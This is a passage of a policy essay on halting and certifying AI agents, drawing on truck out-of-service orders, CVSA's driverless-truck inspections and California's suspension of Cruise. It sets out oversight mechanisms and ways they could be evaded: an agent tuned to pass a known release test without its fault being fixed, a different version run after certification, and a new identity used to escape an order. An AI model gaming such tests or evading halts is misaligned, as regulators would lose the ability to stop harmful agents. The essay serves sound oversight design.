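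A shared register of halt orders would fix the weakness that the New Mexico dispute exposed. If the shop's bank checked the register before each payment, one regulator's order would take effect at every bank that used the register. The bank could also report each time a halted agent tried to pay, which would show how often operators ignore orders. FMCSA has no such record for trucks. An operator could still evade an order by using a new identity, so the register would have to be linked to the checks on new accounts.

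Only the regulator's orders should bind everyone who uses the register. If the register had also listed private refusals by websites, Amazon could have turned its objection to Comet into a ban at every shop and bank that consulted it. Websites could still send evidence to the regulator, which would decide whether it justified an order. Once the regulator lifted an order, the register would also need to remove the entry promptly.

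The time limit differs from trucking practice, where FMCSA's order stands until the agency lifts it. If an emergency order expires after 72 hours, the issuer has a reason to find a reviewer quickly, whereas an open-ended order leaves the operator to press for a review. But a harmful agent could go back to work because an official missed the deadline. The limit should therefore apply only until the reviewer has confirmed the order. After that, the halt should last until the operator passes the test for release.

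That test can be stricter than a carrier's signature on a repair form, because testing software costs little. To be 95% confident that the repaired agent pays fewer than 1% of forged invoices, the regulator would need to see it refuse 299 of them in a row, according to the sampling formula for random checks. The agent should also have to pay a batch of genuine invoices, since one that refused everything would pass the first part. The regulator would need to vary the invoices and keep them secret, or the shop could adjust its agent to pass the test without fixing the fault.

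Passing would show that the tested version works, but the shop could then run a different one. The release should therefore name the version and permissions that passed. If no outside company can confirm which version is running, the regulator might keep a low payment limit after the release and raise it as the agent builds a record of correct payments.

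## Self-driving vehicles as AI systems already subject to roadside halts

Authorities already halt one kind of AI system, the self-driving vehicle, though a halt order against the bicycle shop's agent would be new. Like an AI agent, a self-driving vehicle chooses its own actions, but it acts through steering and brakes instead of software tools. CVSA has developed a way to check driverless trucks, and in 2023 California's regulator took all of one company's driverless taxis off the road.

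### Inspecting a driverless truck before it leaves

During a Level I inspection, the driver presses the brake pedal and switches on the lights when the inspector asks. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and no driver's licence or working hours to check. CVSA began looking for an alternative in 2018, and its board approved an "enhanced" inspection in 2022. This was based partly on the inspection of radioactive shipments, which must have no defects when they leave.

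In the Transportation Research Board's *Enabling Automated Truck Inspection for Safety* (2022), Nick Doko of the California Highway Patrol raised an obvious objection. Truck crash figures had been getting worse since 2010, so why do fewer roadside inspections? CVSA's answer was to move the inspection to the carrier's yard and make it stricter. Its training material and CVSA's *CVSA Enhanced CMV Inspection* (2025) describe these steps:

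1. An employee of the carrier takes a 40-hour course and has to score at least 90% to pass.
2. Before a trip, the employee inspects the tractor and trailer against a 45-page standard. The carrier must repair every defect before the truck leaves.
3. The employee uploads the results and the truck's weight to a CVSA database.
4. As the truck approaches an inspection site, it signals whether its self-driving system is engaged. If it is, officers receive the inspection record.
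5. The truck may drive past the site if the inspection is less than 24 hours old. On a longer trip, a certified inspector has to check it again on the way.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute describes a slightly looser rule for checks during the trip, which lets a truck continue with minor defects that do not affect safety.

Officers assume that a truck sending no signal has a human driver, and they screen it as usual. They can still stop a driverless truck for an imminent hazard, a traffic violation or a breach of size and weight limits, and the truck must be able to respond when they try to pull it over, according to Overdrive's *CVSA launches new autonomous truck inspection program*.

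The inspector works for the carrier, which loses money when a truck fails inspection. CVSA's policy therefore has police carry out random inspections at the carrier's terminals, and officers can compare the uploaded weight with readings from sensors in the road.

### What the first results show

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, has used the programme since April 2023, when it began a pilot between Dallas and Houston with the Texas police and Drivewyze. Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Kodiak and PrePass announced a similar connection to officers in Texas and Louisiana. Officers can let a truck pass or give it other instructions. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that Aurora has hauled freight without drivers since May 2025, but Kodiak appears to be the only company that has published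 results from the programme.

Kodiak's inspectors checked more than 1,000 tractors and trailers in the first year and found over 525 defects, 95% of them on trailers, according to the company's *Enhanced Inspections*. Only 59% of customers' trailers passed, while 70% of trailers from the same customers passed an ordinary driver's check. Customers could quickly fix about nine in ten of the trailers that failed.

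Kodiak attributes the difference between tractors and trailers to its daily checks of its own vehicles. Most customers' trailers had never had an enhanced inspection. But Kodiak's breakdown for customers' trailers includes only 137 of the roughly 500 defects found on all trailers, and it does not explain where the others came from. Kodiak also gives no figures for what police found on trucks that its own inspectors had passed. The random terminal inspections could provide those figures, which would be a much better test of whether a company can inspect itself.

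The programme would need many more inspectors to cover a large fleet. CVSA had certified 68 by June 2025, and Kodiak's inspections of a tractor and trailer took 38 minutes on average. If all 68 inspected trucks for eight hours a day without a break, they could handle:

68 × 480 / 38 ≈ 860 trucks a day

A more serious limit is that the inspection covers the truck's physical condition, so a truck can pass even if its software drives badly. Under CVSA's original proposal, the truck would also have reported that its self-driving system was working and that it was within the conditions it was designed for. That comes closer to checking the software, but it relies on the truck's own report. The working group behind the proposal also saw a need for federal standards on how well such systems drive. In September 2026, the US transport department outlined plans for driverless-truck rules and safety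 standards, according to *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

### How California halted Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour. Cruise later reported that a mapping error had contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

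The next day, Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The department learned about it from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Both accounts could be right if the DMV meeting was one of the three. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, yet those who briefed officials relied on the video and did not describe the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel did not find that they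 had intended to mislead anyone.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. That afternoon the company sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, a report that left out the dragging. Its second report, ten days after the crash, also left it out, although Cruise had already given NHTSA the full video.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, its acts or omissions made testing an unreasonable risk, and the danger required immediate suspension.

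The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. Requesting a hearing would not delay the order. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit. Like the order against J and J Transportation, this one took effect immediately but came late, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video.

The order applied only in California and still allowed testing with a safety driver. But two days later Cruise paused driverless cars nationwide, and it eventually paused supervised and manual driving too. Its chief executive and several other senior staff left. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. It also accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the NHTSA report and agreed to pay $500,000,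 according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

Cruise resumed supervised driving in May 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. Fortune (2024) reports that the company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably made both problems worse, although General Motors did not give it as a reason.

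### One defect in every car

Cruise's cars all ran the same software, so a single crash exposed a fault in the whole fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the company's driving system and estimates that 100% had the defect. Cruise gave the same percentage for 300 copies in an April 2023 recall and for 1,194 copies in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

The DMV reasoned similarly. The car in the crash was operating under the public-service permit, but the department also suspended the testing permit because the test cars might respond to a pedestrian just as badly.

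Shared software also makes repairs faster. By 2 November, nine days after the suspension, Cruise had an update that it said would have kept the car still. Regaining the DMV's confidence was harder, partly because the department depended on Cruise for the evidence. The DMV could have issued a narrower order requiring Cruise to keep its cars stationary after any collision until it fixed the fault. That would have left some cars blocking traffic, and the DMV would have had to trust Cruise to comply.

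The fault would have been very hard to find before release. Cruise estimated that it could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California now requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles in each phase before public service. Even at the higher rate, the chance that one phase would reveal the fault is:

50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.5%

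The cars would have to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, which raises the chance to only about 5%. Simulation can help only if somebody thinks of the right situation to simulate.

### Newer powers in California and Texas

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that give officials options besides suspending a permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes most of the powers in the table.

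| Power | Who uses it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Police | Nothing immediately |
| Emergency exclusion zone | Local emergency officials | Driverless vehicles in one area |
| Targeted restriction | California DMV | Part of a company's operations, by fleet size, place, speed or weather |
| Permit suspension | California DMV | All operations under the permit |
| Suspension or revocation of authorisation | Texas DMV | All operations under the authorisation |

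Since 1 July, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must send it to the DMV within 24 or 72 hours or risk its permit, according to the California DMV (2026). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

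A notice is more like an ordinary truck violation than a roadside out-of-service order, because the vehicle can keep driving. Koopman, quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, argues that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company and that what happens after the notice matters more. Notices could be useful even without fines, since the DMV can combine reports from different cities and spot a fault that no single police officer would recognise.

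During an emergency such as a building fire, local officials can send an electronic instruction to keep driverless vehicles out of the area. Manufacturers have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, and no more vehicles may enter until the emergency ends. They must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Officials do not control the cars directly, so the halt works only if the manufacturer receives the instruction and its software carries it out.

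The same rules allow heavy driverless trucks in California for the first time, but require them to stop at the Highway Patrol's weigh stations. A Kodiak truck that may drive past a station in Texas would therefore have to pull into one in California. For now, someone should be on board to brake, because companies must start by testing with a safety driver. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to get permission to test trucks, and that the Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the rules.

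A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods in driverless vehicles. The Texas DMV can restrict or revoke an authorisation, while police enforce traffic law on the road, according to the DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The DMV had begun enforcing the requirement by June 2026, when it also opened a public complaint process.

In Texas, a company must update the information it gave the department within 30 days of a significant change, and the department can immediately suspend or revoke its authorisation if it doesn't, according to the Office of the Texas Governor. However, The Dallas Express reports that the department is unlikely to act on complaints about dangerous driving unless the conduct could cause serious bodily injury or death. A vehicle that repeatedly blocks a junction might never meet that threshold.

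### Applying this to software agents

The bicycle shop could have a certified tester inspect its agent at the source, before the agent starts work, and give the result to the bank. The agent's certificate should lapse as soon as anyone changes its model, instructions, tools or permissions, rather than after a fixed period like the 24-hour limit, which suits tyres because they wear out. Texas's 30-day deadline for reporting changes would be far too long. A regulator could retest a random sample of certified agents and publish how often its results differed from those of the operators' testers.

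A truck that doesn't transmit a machine-readable status loses only its right to skip the station, because officers can still see it and screen it in the usual way. A bank could similarly offer faster payments to agents that present a valid certificate and apply its normal checks to everyone else. Those checks would have to work for unidentified agents too, since the bank may not be able to tell them from people. Just as road sensors check a truck's declared weight, the bank would also need to check what agents declare, for example by comparing an agent's declared spending limit with its actual payments.

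**Shared defects.** Suppose a fault in a model makes agents pay the wrong account once in every 10 million tasks. A shop whose agent does 100 tasks a day would expect this once in 274 years, but if all agents using the model do a million tasks a day in total, it would happen about every ten days. No single shop could recognise the pattern, so somebody would have to collect reports from many operators, as California's DMV can with police notices.

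Stopping every copy of an agent could be harder than stopping Cruise's cars, because Cruise or General Motors owned all the cars, while many separate businesses may run agents on one model. Restricting only the affected function would often be better than withdrawing the model. If the fault affects only payments, the agents could still read stock lists and compare prices.

California's instruction for self-driving vehicles to leave an emergency zone could also work for a service under attack. If criminals were tricking agents into placing false orders at a marketplace, the marketplace could tell all registered operators to withdraw their agents within two minutes. It would also need to refuse new orders immediately, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in two minutes.

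Investigators of a driverless car crash can find evidence outside the company. The car has a number plate and a location, and police can impound it. The Cruise crash also left an injured person in a public street, so Cruise was never the only source of information. If an AI agent leaks a customer's file, the operator's logs may be the only record, and an operator that left out the worst part of the incident, as Cruise did, might never be found out.

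**Stopping safely.** A car usually has a safe place to stop, which an agent may lack. Even so, stopping a car can cause harm. Cruise designed the pull-over to reduce danger after a collision, but it injured the pedestrian further because the software misunderstood what had happened. An agent's shutdown routine could fail in the same way. For example, if the bicycle shop's agent cancels unfinished orders whenever it receives a halt, it could cancel a paid order that it wrongly classed as unfinished. Testers should halt the agent at awkward moments and with misleading records, and check what it does next.
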